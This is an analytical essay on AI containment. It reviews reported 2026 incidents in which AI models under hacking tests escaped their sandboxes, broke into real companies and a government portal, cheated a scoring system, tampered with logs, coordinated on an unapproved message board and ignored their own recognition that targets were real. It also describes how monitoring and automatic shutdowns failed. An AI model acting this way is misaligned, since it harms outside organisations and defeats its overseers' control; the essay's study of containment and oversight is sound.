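AI companies already confine their models during testing, but in software sandboxes rather than sealed buildings. In 2026 four of the largest companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### The disclosures

The first, milder warning came in April, when Anthropic described a test in which a simulated user told an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic saw no sign that the model could reach its own weights or the company's internal systems.

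On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models taking an internal test of hacking ability had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, but the alert that led to the discovery did not come until 19 July, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

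The news prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems and stole a security company's login details.

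Meta followed on 5 August. According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one company and changed its internal systems.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into real companies but disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified a target as real.

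Older break-ins by OpenAI's agents also became public in September. Australia's government revealed that in June one had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister said that no personal information was believed to be involved at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

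All of these events began before OpenAI tightened its security in August. But on 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Monitoring software raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, Forkast reported in *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI considered this less serious than the July incident.

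There may be many more cases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one set of these tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 tasks it could complete only by escaping its sandbox, and it tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs.

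### Whether the models or the tests were at fault

Anthropic mostly blamed the test environment. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open. The models had been told to break into a target, and they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. They used basic techniques and kept to their assigned task. In one of the three cases, the newest model realized its target was real and stopped.

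Meta gave a similar explanation and had also used Irregular as its testing partner, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. O'Brien (2026) argues more generally in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the breakouts reveal flaws in evaluation rather than rogue models.

Some of OpenAI's findings also support this view. The company had turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had not switched on its software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during the original test. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than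 a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

The other side's best evidence also comes from OpenAI. Its models reached the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), not through a connection someone had left open. Some of them also recognised the boundary. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to join in. If those agents could tell that the attack was wrong, it is hard to argue that the others had no way of knowing.

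Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by another investigator, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, though some people at the company see it as a one-off, according to Mills.

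Even in Anthropic's cases, the open connection does not fully excuse the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks correctly gave the year as 2026.

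Each side is right about some of the incidents. A wrong setting explains how Anthropic's and Meta's models reached the internet, but not how OpenAI's did or why Opus 4.7 kept going. Whether staff error or the AI's actions caused a breach matters less for containment than for alignment. Foot-and-mouth virus got out of Pirbright because of a neglected drain. A facility for a superintelligence would have to withstand its own staff's mistakes as well as the AI's efforts. The cause still affects the remedy, because engineers can check for an open connection before every test but not for a flaw that no one has discovered.

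The models were trying to pass the test, much like Babcock and colleagues' imaginary Super Mario player, and neither company found a model with a secret plan of its own. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had found it as well. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

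An AI may therefore break out simply because it can't finish its task inside, even if it doesn't want freedom. A superintelligence's owners would presumably give it their hardest problems. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. This should help with models that are merely too persistent, but it improves the models' alignment rather than their containment.

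### The network inside the walls

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can attack simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI, these tests show that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly carry out long attacks with many steps.

A simulation can't fully show how a model would perform against a real company with its own security staff. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded from that incident that the ability carries over to real networks. The agents began attacking OpenAI's internal networks again on 13 July, and an alert exposed them six days later.

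These attacks are better evidence of what an AI could do inside a sealed facility than of whether it could get out. An AI that escaped its sandbox in an air-gapped data centre would still have no connection to the outside world, but it could reach other machines on the internal network. If it took those over, it might be able to falsify the logs and change what staff saw on their screens, so that they could no longer trust their computers even though the air gap was intact. A careful designer would therefore assume that the AI will eventually control the internal network, and would put the most important limits in hardware that the AI can't reprogram, such as the one-way data links in RAND's 2026 design.

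### What a failed sandbox says about a sealed building

None of the companies reported that a model had crossed an air gap. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software and could itself reach the internet. The company had allowed this because some tasks needed the software, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers won't really try to box their AIs. Anthropic's sandboxes had an ordinary internet connection that neither it nor Irregular knew about. A machine with no network cable and no radio would have prevented both kinds of failure.

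The sandboxes were also almost the only barrier. When companies test a model's hacking ability, they turn off its other safeguards to find out the worst it can do. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said this may have contributed to some of the incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In a BSL-4 laboratory, by contrast, the most dangerous work requires the most barriers.

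The incidents are therefore poor evidence about how well the strongest possible containment would work, but they are better evidence about ordinary software sandboxes. If models well short of superintelligence can get out of a sandbox, a superintelligence almost certainly could too. Successful containment would have been much weaker evidence, because a sandbox that holds today's models might not hold the next ones.

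These events support Babcock and colleagues' requirements for a container. They wanted tests running at the same time to be unable to communicate, but OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries. They wanted logs that the AI could not alter, and some agents tried to alter logs. They also wanted a clean machine after every test. OpenAI wiped the message board in early July only as a side effect of other repairs, and the agents had built a new one by 8 July. Some of the models had already used a similar message board during training, and the repairs could not remove what they had learned there.

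The three break-ins that Anthropic found involved six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should still expect several failures at that rate, so this rate per run can't be compared directly with a rate per laboratory per year. The count may also be too low. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records in the Hugging Face case "super, super unreliable".

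People's decisions are the part of this incident most likely to recur in a sealed building. OpenAI's staff had two chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face and did not take either. Stronger containment alone would not have made them act.

### Who is told, who can stop the work and who restarts it

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and to agents using an improvised message board, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had disrupted the service they were misusing. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found, but the leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the message board. They let the tests resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

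Biologists have made similar mistakes. The BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei had no procedure for reporting incidents, and British authorities eased their checks after the Pirbright leak while a farm was still infected. The difference is that governments have authority over biology laboratories. Canadian law requires laboratories to report exposures to the government. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program can suspend a laboratory's registration, and the laboratory then can't decide for itself when to restart.

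AI companies had much more discretion in 2026. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records. Four days later it told its partner and began contacting the victims, and three days after that it published an account. Google decided its cases did not warrant public disclosure. Australia's prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how long the company took to disclose the Medicare break-in, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Hugging Face had to detect and stop its intruders by itself. It announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had realised its models were responsible.

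OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The September escape was an early test of these rules. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, a person was reviewing the alert within three minutes, yet the run went on for hours. Detection had improved from weeks to minutes, but stopping the model was still far too slow for an AI that might do its damage in seconds.

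OpenAI has also been willing to halt its own work. It paused some training for two weeks after the July incident and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused again in September and said it would not restart the run from which the agent had escaped. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline training environments and announces that frontier training is resuming. Before that, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is much better for a company to find these weaknesses in a planned exercise, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had fixed enough of them to resume safely.

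Outside investigators had a smaller role. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

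In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) satirizes the year's events by retelling them as if the AI companies were virology laboratories. Their viruses keep leaking into competitors and foreign governments while the laboratories boast about how dangerous their next virus will be. An imaginary member of the public grows increasingly alarmed and wonders why nobody outside the laboratories is in charge. Rasmussen contrasts this with real virology, which institutions and governments regulate at several levels, and says virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks.

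She is right about the difference in oversight, but virology's record is worse than she suggests. The influenza strain that returned in 1977 probably came from human research, and the Soviet government hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for years. Regulation didn't prevent the live anthrax shipments from Dugway. An outside regulator would probably not have found the software flaw that OpenAI's models used, but it could have required the staff on call on 27 June to stop the test until someone with no stake in finishing it had looked at the evidence.
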